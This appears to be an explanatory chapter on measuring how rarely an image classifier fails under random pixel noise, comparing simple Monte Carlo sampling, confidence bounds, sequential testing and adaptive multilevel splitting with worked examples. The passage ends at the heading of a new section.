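# Estimating rare neural network failures with adaptive multilevel splitting

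## The failure probability of a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. If we add a little random noise to every pixel of a cat photograph that the network labels correctly, it will still label most of the noisy copies "cat", but it may label a few "dog" or "frog". The share it mislabels is the network's failure probability around that photograph, which can be one in fifty or one in a billion. Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS) is a statistical method for estimating such probabilities when they are too small to measure by generating noisy copies and counting the failures.

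Kahn and Harris described multilevel splitting, the basic form of the method, in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Reliability engineers use a close relative, described in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), that encloses the rare event in a series of larger and less rare events, each containing the next. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS) to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), and the definitions below are theirs.

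### Network, score and input distribution

The network is already trained, and the same input always gives the same output. For each class, it computes a raw number called the logit, then labels the input with the class that has the largest logit.

The score condenses those logits into one number that tells how close an input is to failure. Let c be the class that the network gives the clean photograph, and let zᵢ(x) be the logit of class i on an input x. Then

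s(x) = max over i ≠ c of ( zᵢ(x) − z_c(x) ).

Suppose the clean photograph has logits of 7.1 for cat, 4.3 for dog and 1.0 for frog. Its score is 4.3 − 7.1 = −2.8. A noisy copy with logits of 5.2 for cat and 5.6 for dog scores +0.4, which counts as a failure, as does a tie, which scores zero. A copy that scores −0.1 is still labeled cat but is close to failing. AMLS depends on knowing how close each copy is, which the label alone doesn't show.

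Since c is the label the network gives the clean image, a changed label is a mistake only if c was correct. A network that keeps a wrong label under noise is not robust in any useful sense. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, therefore leaves misclassified images out of its noise measurements.

The input distribution p(x) specifies how inputs are drawn at random. A common choice is to add uniform noise of size ε to an image, which shifts each pixel value independently by an amount between −ε and ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its noisy copies fill a 3,072-dimensional box.

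With X standing for a random input drawn from p, the failure probability is

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx,

where 1{…} equals one if the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise. For uniform noise this is simply the fraction of the box's volume on which the network fails. Nobody has a usable formula for the shape of that region in a large network, which is why the integral calls for sampling.

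A classifier's failure probability depends on the input distribution as well as the network, so a reported probability is incomplete without that distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over the test images that it labelled correctly, the network failed on 2.36% of noisy copies under uniform noise of size 0.03 and on 52.93% at size 0.12. The failure rate also varied with the type of noise. At size 0.1, it was 38.35% with uniform noise and 55.8% with Gaussian noise.

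### Whether a failure exists, and how near it lies

Most research on robustness has examined whether the same neighbourhood of noisy images contains any failing input, how far away the nearest one is, and which one produces the largest error. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes these questions from how probable a failure is.

Formal verification determines whether a failing input exists, by either proving that the network satisfies a property on every input in a region or producing a counterexample. If no failing input exists, the failure probability is zero. Under uniform noise, the probability is also zero when failing inputs exist but fill no volume, such as a single isolated point.

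Such proofs take a lot of computation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which ReLUs are passing their input through, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300-ReLU aircraft collision-avoidance networks they tested. Their algorithm proved several properties of those networks by ignoring many of the ReLUs. They argued, though, that the general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP.

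Their proof had gaps because it relied on guessing a failing input and checking it, without showing that some failing input can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. This is a worst-case result, and verifiers do succeed on particular networks. Even then, the verifier's proof concerns an idealised calculation, and rounding can change what the network does. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network, built to exploit rounding, whose test accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

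A yes-or-no answer also can't show which of two imperfect networks is safer. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and proposes counting the failing inputs instead. Its "violation rate", the number of failing inputs divided by the total number of inputs in the region, is the failure probability under a uniform distribution on a finite grid. On the paper's toy network, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points failed, a rate of 87.7%. Exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, so computing an exact failure probability is no easier than proving that there are no failures.

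In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute guaranteed bounds on the failure probability, which no sampling method can offer. Their algorithm splits the input region into pieces, proves some safe and others unsafe, and keeps splitting the rest. The probabilities of the safe and unsafe pieces give the bounds. On a collision-avoidance case study, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Webb and colleagues judged formal verification infeasible for the large image networks they had in mind, so they accepted a statistical estimate in order to handle networks of that size.

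Adversarial robustness concerns the distance to the nearest failing input. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers usually know only upper and lower bounds on this distance. An attack, which is a deliberate search for a failing input, gives an upper bound because it may miss a nearer failure. A verifier gives a lower bound.

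Two networks can have the same distance to their nearest failure but very different failure probabilities. Suppose a picture has only ten pixels, and uniform noise independently changes each one by between −1 and 1, in units of ε. Network A fails whenever the first pixel's change is at least 0.9, which happens in 5% of noisy pictures. Network B fails only if, in addition, each of the other nine changes lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Both networks have the same nearest failure, in which the first pixel is raised by 0.9 and the rest are unchanged. But each of B's nine extra conditions has probability 0.1, so B's failure probability is 0.05 × 0.1⁹ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, a billion times smaller than A's.

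Distance to the nearest failure and failure probability can even rank two classifiers in opposite orders. If B's threshold for the first pixel drops from 0.9 to 0.5, its nearest failure is closer than A's, yet its failure probability is still only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Baluta and colleagues draw a pair of classifiers with this reversal and give randomized smoothing as a case where it matters. This defence labels an image by majority vote over noisy copies, so the better network for it is the one that fails on fewer copies, however close its nearest failure is.

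Are real networks this awkward? If the boundary between right and wrong answers were a flat plane, distance and probability would carry the same information. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the relation for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel value. If the failure probability is μ, the nearest failure lies at distance

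d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and failures on 1% of noisy copies, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies much farther out, at 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, because almost all of its noise runs parallel to the plane and brings it no nearer to failure. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for gently curved boundaries: in a random direction the change needed to flip a label is larger than the smallest sufficient change by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of dimensions.

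Ford and colleagues compared several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with the flat-boundary formula and found that it was approximately right for most test images. Their comparison supports using distance as a rough guide to failure rates around 1%, where they tested it, but gives little support for using it to estimate the probability of rare failures. Solved for the failure probability, the formula gives μ = Φ(−d/σ), which is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for d = 5σ and 1 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 6σ. If an attack overstated a true distance of 5σ as 6σ, the estimated failure probability would be about 290 times too small, even if the boundary were perfectly flat.

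Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness can differ in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in different ways and tested them with AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, and with uniform noise of size 0.03. The attack figures cover all test images, while the noise figures cover only those that the network labelled correctly without noise.

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct under noise |
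|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% |
| With uniform noise added | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% |
| On images from an attack (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% |

The first two networks do equally badly under attack, but the ordinary one fails 2.7 times as often under noise, so the two measures are not interchangeable. They are related, though, because training against attacks improved both. That training also lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

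### Faults by chance and faults by design

The failure probability is the right measure when failures arise by chance and some rate of failure is tolerable. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training it to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that demanding correct behaviour on every nearby input is too strict when nobody is choosing the inputs maliciously, since a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. This argument depends on how well the input distribution matches the real one. Where the real distribution is unknown, they suggest substituting a standard one. The resulting probability is still informative about the network, but it need not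 match the failure rate in use.

A low failure probability gives little assurance when someone can control even a small part of the input, because an attacker does not draw inputs from p(x). Network B above fails on one noisy picture in 20 billion, but someone who can set the pixels can make it fail every time. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the closest failure may matter more against an effective adversary, and that their method can miss failures that occupy too small a share of the input distribution. For a flat boundary, Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions will typically find a failure at about ten times the smallest sufficient distance. In a picture with 3,072 values, a change in a random direction must be about 55 times as large as the smallest sufficient change.

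### Estimators and Markov chain moves

An estimator is a rule for estimating an unknown number from random samples. The most basic one here is simple Monte Carlo, which runs the network on independent noisy copies of the input and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate. Each run uses different copies and gives a different estimate, so we judge an estimator by its results over many runs.

If an estimator is run many times, its bias is the difference between the average of its answers and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Suppose the true failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁶. Five runs of simple Monte Carlo with 100,000 copies each might give 0, 0, 10⁻⁵, 0 and 10⁻⁵. Simple Monte Carlo has no bias, and these answers average 4 × 10⁻⁶, but any single one is nearly useless.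 Another method might give 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Its variance is tiny, but its bias is half the true value, and the close agreement between runs would not reveal that bias.

For small probabilities, the useful measure of spread is the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the true value. Engineers call this the coefficient of variation. A standard deviation of 0.001 is only 0.2% of a probability of one half, but it is a thousand times a probability of one in a million. As failures become rarer, simple Monte Carlo needs more draws to keep the relative error constant.

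AMLS avoids much of this computation by working with noisy images that are already close to failure, such as those with a score of at least −1. Drawing such images directly would require a description of the region they occupy. AMLS instead starts from an image known to be in the region and changes it at random in a way that preserves the distribution. This is a Markov chain move, meaning that the next image depends on the current one but not on earlier ones.

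For uniform noise the rule is short. Propose a small random change to the pixels, with each change as likely as its reverse. If the new image is still inside the noise box and still scores at least −1, accept it. Otherwise keep the old image and count it again. The general rule, named Metropolis–Hastings, accepts a proposed image x′ in place of x with probability

min{ 1, γ(x′) g(x | x′) / ( γ(x) g(x′ | x) ) }.

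Here γ is the input distribution, set to zero outside the permitted region, and g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. With uniform noise and symmetric proposals, the fraction is always one or zero, which gives the short rule.

The method depends on keeping the old image after a rejection. For example, suppose a counter moves along a row of ten squares, trying to step left or right with equal chance, and only squares 8, 9 and 10 are permitted. If it stays put whenever a step would leave the permitted squares, it spends a third of its time on each, as a uniform distribution requires. If it always stepped inwards from squares 8 and 10 instead, it would spend half its time on square 9.

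These moves preserve the right distribution, but they do not produce independent samples. After one small change, an image still closely resembles its starting point, and the resemblance disappears only after many moves. A thousand such images can therefore carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The speed at which the resemblance disappears is called the chain's mixing. Larger changes would mix faster, but in a space of thousands of dimensions the algorithm rejects most of them. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) describes this problem in engineering, where the original Metropolis algorithm produced very highly correlated samples in high dimensions.

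## When simple Monte Carlo is enough and when it is not

Let p be the true failure probability and N the number of draws in a simple Monte Carlo run. To find the error of the estimate, count each draw as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. A single count has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent counts divides the variance by N, so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives

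relative error = √( (1 − p) / (Np) ).

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to one, so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures in N draws, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up, however many draws that takes. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. Beck and Zuev (2015) rearrange the formula in *Rare Event Simulation* to show that a relative error of r takes about 1/(pr²) draws, or 100/p for a 10% error.

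### The price of a hundred failures

Simple Monte Carlo needs relatively few samples to measure common failures. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 described above failed on 2.36% of noisy copies, averaged over the test images. Estimating that average with 10% relative error takes about 4,100 draws, each a noisy copy of a randomly chosen image. Averages over a test set tend to be this easy to estimate because some fragile images dominate them, as Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) point out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. The failure probability around a single robust image can be many orders of magnitude lower.

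Webb and colleagues reported how long simple Monte Carlo took on three networks. The smallest has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. The largest is a DenseNet, an image network with about two million parameters, trained on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. The last three columns show the time needed for a relative error of 10%, calculated from the reported speeds.

| Network | Reported speed | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻⁷ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
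|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-input collision network | 10¹⁰ draws in 3 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 18 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Image network with two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ draws in 20 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| DenseNet | 5 × 10⁶ draws in an hour | 2 hours | 8 days | 20,000 hours |

For the DenseNet, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with simple Monte Carlo requires 10¹¹ draws, or more than two years of continuous running, whereas each AMLS estimate on that network took five to fifteen minutes. The draws are independent, so a thousand machines could share them and finish in 20 hours, but the total computation would be the same. A machine ten times as fast could estimate failures only ten times as rare in the same time.

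If p is 10⁻⁹ and sampling stops after an hour, the 5 million draws have a 99.5% chance of containing no failure, which would make the estimate zero rather than a rough approximation of p.

### What a run without failures proves

A run without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance that N independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when Np reaches ln 20, or about 3. If p were above 3/N, a run of N draws would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound. At confidence 1 − δ, the bound is ln(1/δ)/N. Certifying that p is at most 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence therefore takes about three billion draws without a failure. On the DenseNet, those draws would take 600 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to estimate p.

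The bound that needs fewer draws is useful only if the network's failure probability is far below the limit of 10⁻⁹. A network exactly at the limit will fail three times on average in three billion draws, and has only a 5% chance of no failures. To have a 95% chance of no failures, a network needs a failure probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly sixty times below the limit.

A run that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. Webb and colleagues drew 10¹⁰ inputs for each of 172 properties that the collision network was known to violate on at least one input. They found no violations for eight of these properties. For each of those eight, the draws support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of a violation.

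The usual textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation) is unsafe when a run produces only a handful of failures, and it has zero width when there are none. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution of the failure count and has at least the stated confidence for every N and p. With one failure in N draws, its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.7/N, compared with 2.6/N from the textbook formula. The exact interval requires independent draws, so it can't be applied directly to particles that AMLS has copied and moved.

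The analyst must also fix N in advance. Suppose p is 3/N and the analyst discards any run with a failure, then starts again with new random numbers. Two attempts give almost a 10% chance of a clean run, double the stated 5%. Ray and Thakkar (2026) note in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that two common bounds hold only at a fixed sample size. Their tool, which estimates how often ordinary software fails, uses a bound that remains valid whenever sampling stops.

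Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, use a run with no failures to certify classifiers. If the network classifies all (2/θ)(ln(1/δ) + 1) draws correctly, p is at most θ with confidence 1 − δ, for any network and input distribution. Their choice of δ = 10⁻⁵ requires 25/θ draws. The calculation above needs only 11.5/θ for the same guarantee; their number is larger because they rely on a general theorem that gives a looser bound. They also treat one wrong class at a time, which is unnecessary with the score defined earlier because it takes the maximum over all wrong classes.

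Their experiments show that sampling can certify much wider ranges of noise than a worst-case calculation. On networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), they searched for the largest box of uniform noise that would still pass. For ReLU networks, the boxes were about 7 to 44 times as wide as those from PROVEN, an earlier method that bounds the network's output in the worst case and then calculates a probability from those bounds. The two methods gave much closer results on linear classifiers, where the worst-case step is exact. Unlike a worst-case bound, the sampling certificate has a chance δ of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. That chance applies separately to every box size tried, but with δ = 10⁻⁵, the chances for twenty sizes add up to only 2 in 10,000.

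### A test that stops early

A clean run is no help to someone who expects a few failures and wants to know whether they are few enough. Baluta and colleagues built a tool for this, PROVERO, which decides whether p is below a limit θ. The user also sets a tolerance η and a permitted chance of error δ. The tool relies on Chernoff bounds, which limit how often the observed share of failures, p̂, strays far from p:

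Pr(p̂ ≥ p + η) ≤ exp(−Nη²/(3p)),

Pr(p̂ ≤ p − η) ≤ exp(−Nη²/(2p)).

Used directly, with no assumption about p, these bounds call for 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO usually needs far fewer because it tries easier comparisons first. Each comparison takes two values θ₁ < θ₂, makes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

draws, and uses one cutoff between the two values to decide whether p lies below θ₁ or above θ₂. The farther apart they are, the fewer draws it takes.

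When θ is larger than η, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compare 0 with θ. This costs (2/θ) ln(1/δ′) draws, and if none of them fails the answer is "yes, p is below the limit".
2. Compare θ + η with 1. If the observed share of failures is above the cutoff between these two values, the answer is "no".
3. If neither comparison settles the matter, halve both intervals towards the limit and repeat.
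4. Once the intervals have shrunk to the width of the tolerance, compare θ with θ + η directly.

Here δ′ is δ divided by the largest possible number of comparisons, which keeps the total chance of error below δ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a network that never fails passes after about 150 draws. In an example with the same settings and a true failure probability of 0.3, Baluta and colleagues needed 4,246 draws to return "no".

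Across 38 networks for MNIST and ImageNet, PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer draws than the direct method. Checking VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, took about 658,000 draws and roughly half an hour per image at θ = η = 0.001.

Those savings are relative to a baseline that needs many draws, and a "yes" rules out only values of p above θ + η, not all values above θ. In one MNIST experiment θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" established that p was at most 0.0011, eleven times the nominal limit. About 4,200 draws with no failures would support the same upper bound at the same 99% confidence, whereas PROVERO averaged about 80,000 draws. With the extra draws, PROVERO can still answer "yes" after a few failures, and its "no" also carries a guarantee.

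Even with early stopping, rarer failures take more draws to assess. If the tolerance shrinks along with the limit, so that η = θ, only the final comparison can return "yes", and it takes about (14/θ) ln(1/δ′) draws. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, contrast this growth in proportion to 1/θ with the computation needed for splitting, which grows as log(1/θ).

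### Rarity and dimension

The relative error of simple Monte Carlo, √((1 − p)/(Np)), does not depend on the input dimension, so the number of pixels does not explain why the method fails on images. If a network fails on one input in a thousand, 100,000 draws measure its failure probability with a relative error of about 10%, whether each input consists of six numbers or 150,000. Beck and Zuev add that the shape of the failure region makes no difference either, even if it is as irregular as a fractal. Few other methods are so unaffected by dimension. A grid with just two values for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers has about 10⁹²⁵ points, and the weights in importance sampling tend to become very uneven in high dimension.

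High dimension hurts simple Monte Carlo by making the failure probability p small. Fawzi and colleagues found that in d dimensions, a random change must be of order √d times as large as the smallest change that flips the label. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extend this result to several other kinds of noise, measuring random noise by the size at which it flips the label in a chosen fraction of draws.

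With uniform noise in a box, and a linear score whose weights are w₁, …, w_d, the factor between the two sizes is

(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / √(w₁² + … + w_d²),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the chosen fraction. If only one pixel counts, the expression equals 1 and high dimension gives no protection at all. If all the weights are equal in size, it equals √d. For weights pointing in a random direction it is close to 0.8√d, or about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

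Franceschi and colleagues checked the prediction on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG16, using 200 ImageNet images. It matched the measured noise sizes well, but they tested it at a failure fraction of 1.5%, which is not rare. The gap between their upper and lower bounds widens as the fraction shrinks. Baluta and colleagues found a similar agreement between noise and attacks at a threshold of one in a thousand, where the largest noise size that passed their test had an average correlation of 0.86 with the distance at which the PGD attack first succeeded.

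For rarer failures, real networks can depart widely from the flat-boundary picture, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance a, and the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r in n dimensions, the chance of crossing is at most ½(1 − a²/r²)^(n/2). For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball whose radius is five times the size of the smallest successful attack, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. They then tested classifiers trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, making 2,000 random draws around each image that an attack could flip. For the median pair of classes, at least one draw from a ball of this size changed the label for 2.57% of the test images. With a radius ten times the size of the attack, this rose to 40.57%, although the flat-boundary bound is only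 10⁻⁷ per draw.

Either the boundaries bend towards the image, or the attacks missed nearer failures. The experiment does support the general point that noise misses most of the failures an attack finds. On ImageNet, with noise ten times the size of the attack, the 2,000 draws flipped only 2.5% of the attackable images for one network and 1.4% for another. But for the fragile minority of images, a failure probability calculated from the attack distance would have been too small by more than twenty orders of magnitude, so such probabilities have to be measured.

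### When to choose simple Monte Carlo

The choice depends on the likely failure probability, p, and the number of network calls available, B. For an estimate with a relative error of 10%, simple Monte Carlo is the better choice if p is likely to be at least 100/B. If the goal is only to show that p is below some limit L, simple Monte Carlo is enough when B is at least 3/L and p is likely to be far below L. An hour on the DenseNet allows 5 million draws, which is enough to estimate probabilities down to 2 × 10⁻⁵ or set 95% upper bounds down to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

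Since p is unknown, it makes sense to begin with a simple Monte Carlo run of fixed size. If the run produces a hundred failures, the relative error is about 10% and splitting is unnecessary. Ten failures give a relative error of about 32%, which is enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. If there are no failures, the run still gives the upper bound of 3/N on p, and splitting can be used next.

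When there is enough compute for simple Monte Carlo, there is little reason to use a more complex method. Its estimate is unbiased for every N, and it has no levels to set and no Markov chain that might mix badly. The work can be split across any number of machines, and an auditor can rerun it from the stored random seeds and recount the failures. Webb and colleagues used it as the reference for AMLS wherever failures were common enough to count.

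## Running adaptive multilevel splitting step by step

Suppose a first run of 1,000 noisy images produces no failures. Some of those images came closer to failing than others, but simple Monte Carlo doesn't use that information. AMLS gives higher scores to images closer to failing, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and makes altered copies of them. It then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the copies and repeats the process until enough of the copies fail. If it keeps one image in ten for six rounds, and the images it keeps in the sixth round are all failures, the failure probability is about one in a million.

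### From particle physics to images

*Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes the rule that Kahn and Harris used for particles passing through matter. When a particle enters a more important region, it is split into two particles, each with half the original weight. Halving the weights keeps the expected total the same, so the extra particles add information without inflating the estimate.

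The number of copies has to suit the difficulty of reaching the next region. Suppose there are 1,000 particles, each with a one-in-ten chance of getting there. Making ten copies of each particle that arrives keeps the population near 1,000. With 20 copies, the population doubles at every region and reaches about 64,000 after six, while with five copies it halves each time and falls to about 16. Glasserman and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of models, the best choice keeps the expected population constant.

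Kahn and Harris's particles move at random, so two copies of one particle soon separate, but two copies of a noisy image would stay identical because the image doesn't move. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, had the same difficulty with engineering problems and used Markov chain moves to separate the copies. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, credit Au and Beck with the first use of splitting on such problems. They add that rare-event specialists overlooked the work because Au and Beck called it subset simulation and never mentioned splitting.

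Classical splitting also requires choosing the levels in advance, which is difficult without knowing how rare each one is. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, set the levels from the samples during the run and called the method adaptive multilevel splitting. They tested it on a random path with a steady downward drift, for which a formula gives the probability of climbing from 1 to 12 before falling to 0. That probability is 2.412 × 10⁻¹⁰, and their estimate with 20,000 particles was within about 5% of it. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 × 10¹² paths for a relative error of 5%.

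The two lines of work had merged by 2014, when *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) treated subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for one method. Webb and colleagues applied the method to neural networks with a few changes, described below. Their version discards a fixed share of the particles at each level, whereas Guyader and colleagues replace only the lowest-scoring particle each time.

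### The failure probability as a product

Choose levels −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0 for the score. An input that reaches one level has necessarily reached all the lower ones, so the chain rule of probability gives

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K,

where P_k = P( s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_{k−1} ).

The equation holds for any choice of levels. With well-chosen levels, every factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples, even when the product is tiny.

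A classifier with a flat boundary makes a good test case, because we can calculate its failure probability exactly. Let x be the noise added to an image, with an independent standard Gaussian value for each pixel, and let the score be

s(x) = u·x − τ,

where u is a vector of length one that points straight at the boundary. The number u·x is the distance that the noise carries the image in that direction, and the image fails once this distance reaches τ. In any number of dimensions, u·x has a standard normal distribution. Setting τ = 4.753 therefore makes the failure probability p equal to 10⁻⁶.

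If each factor is to be 0.1, the levels must be as follows.

| Level | Threshold on u·x | Score | Chance that a random input reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1.28 | −3.47 | 10⁻¹ |
| L₂ | 2.33 | −2.43 | 10⁻² |
| L₃ | 3.09 | −1.66 | 10⁻³ |
| L₄ | 3.72 | −1.03 | 10⁻⁴ |
| L₅ | 4.26 | −0.49 | 10⁻⁵ |
| L₆ | 4.75 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The gaps between thresholds shrink from 1.04 to 0.49 because the normal distribution thins out faster farther into the tail. For a real network, we couldn't write this table in advance because we don't know the shape of the score's distribution, so AMLS finds the thresholds as it runs.

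### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of particles N, the survival fraction ρ, the number of Markov chain moves M, and a stopping threshold P_min. The running estimate starts at one. Webb and colleagues' algorithm then goes through these steps.

1. Draw N particles independently from the input distribution.
2. Compute the particles' scores and sort them from highest to lowest. Take the score in position ρN. If it is negative, it becomes the new level. Otherwise the new level is zero.
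3. Count the share of particles that score at or above the new level, and multiply the running estimate by this share.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Make a new set of N particles by drawing N times, with replacement, from the particles that reached the level.
6. Apply M Metropolis–Hastings moves to each new particle, rejecting any proposal that scores below the level.
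7. If the level is zero, return the running estimate and the particles. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In practice the algorithm adds up the logarithms of the shares, which avoids trouble with very small numbers.

In the linear example, we use N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1. Among the first 1,000 random inputs, the largest value of u·x is typically about 3.2, well short of the 4.75 needed to fail, and the chance that any of them fails is only 0.1%. The hundredth-largest value is close to 1.28, so the first level is a score of about −3.47. The algorithm records a share of 0.1 and discards 900 particles.

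The hundred survivors need no weighting or correction, because removing every input below the level from a random sample of all inputs leaves a random sample of those above it. The only problem is that there are too few survivors, so the algorithm draws from them 1,000 times with replacement. This restores the population to its full size, with about ten copies of each survivor.

The moves in step 6 turn the copies into different inputs that follow the same distribution, and some of these score higher than any input so far. Without these moves, the number of distinct particles would drop from 1,000 to 100, then to 10, then to one, and no score would ever exceed the best in the original draw.

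For Gaussian noise, Guyader and colleagues give a convenient move. Draw fresh standard Gaussian noise W, choose a step size σ, and propose

x′ = (x + σW) / √(1 + σ²).

If x is standard Gaussian, then so is x′, and drawing x and then proposing x′ is as likely as drawing x′ and then proposing x. The algorithm can therefore accept any proposal whose score stays above the level, a rule as simple as the one for uniform noise. Each proposal requires one network call to compute its score, even if the proposal is rejected.

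The step size σ strongly affects how often proposals are accepted. For a particle at u·x = 4.30 and a level of 4.26, a proposal with σ = 0.1 stays above the level a little more than half the time, but it is nearly identical to the old particle. The acceptance rate falls to 17% with σ = 0.5 and 4% with σ = 1. Most large steps fail because the particle is already in an unlikely region, and a random change tends to move it back towards ordinary inputs.

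Webb and colleagues used a random walk for uniform noise and adjusted its step size during the run, aiming to accept about 23.4% of proposals. After each set of M moves, they halved a particle's step size if its acceptance rate was below this target and multiplied it by 1.02 if it was above. It takes 35 increases to undo one halving, and a run with six levels can widen a step by little more than 10%. It therefore seems safer to start with steps that are too large than too small.

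They also moved every particle at each level, whereas Guyader and colleagues' version moves only the replacements. This takes about 11% more calls at ρ = 0.1, but the particles grow alike more slowly over many levels. Only a particle's position after its last move counts as a sample. The M − 1 moves before it take the particle away from its starting point.

In the second round, about a tenth of the moved particles exceed 2.33 and become the next survivors. The following rounds work in the same way. After the fifth, every particle has a u·x of about 4.26 or more, and an input that was originally a one-in-a-million event now turns up about once in ten. If 118 of the 1,000 particles fail, the algorithm sets the last level to zero and returns

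0.1⁵ × 0.118 = 1.18 × 10⁻⁶.

A run may also need a seventh level. The true probability in this example is exactly 0.1⁶, so the score in position 100 at the sixth round is just below zero in roughly half of all runs. The algorithm then uses that score as its sixth level, and most particles fail on the next round. These runs give estimates below 10⁻⁶, while runs that finish in six levels give estimates of 10⁻⁶ or more.

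A run that returns a positive estimate also returns N failing inputs, although some may be duplicates or near-duplicates. These inputs prove that failures exist, even if the estimate is inaccurate. With good moves, they also show what failures look like when they arise by chance from the input distribution, which the output of an attack does not. Webb and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to train a more robust network.

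### When there may be no failures at all

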